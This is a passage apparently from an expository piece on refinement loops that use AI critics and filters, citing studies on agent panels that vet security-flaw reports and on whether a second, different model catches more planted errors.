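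Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a search for security flaws in widely used software. Some agents only tried to refute reported flaws, and they saw each claim without the reasoning behind it. The process discarded about 79% of roughly 171 reports. But before it took its final form, ten reviewing agents unanimously endorsed a serious flaw that did not exist. A single test refuted it, and Agarwal then made a practical test compulsory. This is one person's account of a method that changed during the work, and it does not separate the effects of the method's parts.

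*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a routing rule for panels of models that check factual claims. When the panel accepts a claim but the risk of shared error is high, the system sends the claim to be checked against evidence. A refinement loop could treat criticism the same way, reserving outside checks for the criticisms on which the critic and filter agree most readily.

### Problems that never reach the filter

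A filter only removes reports, so it cannot recover problems that the critic missed. If the drafts in the first example contained 50 real problems and the critic reported 40 of them, filtering would reduce the share of real problems that reaches the reviser from 80% to 72%.

Adding critics before the filter can help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song compared pairs of reviews on the 150 planted errors described earlier. Two reviews in new sessions by the Claude model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, offered no advantage over a same-model review. Extra critics also raise more false alarms, so the filter's selectivity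 matters more.

The filter's mistakes are harder to notice than the critic's, because nobody acts on a discarded report. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected one real flaw because they thought an attacker would need an impractically large file to trigger it. The flaw was reconsidered only because another agent, told to look for ways to exploit it, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it.
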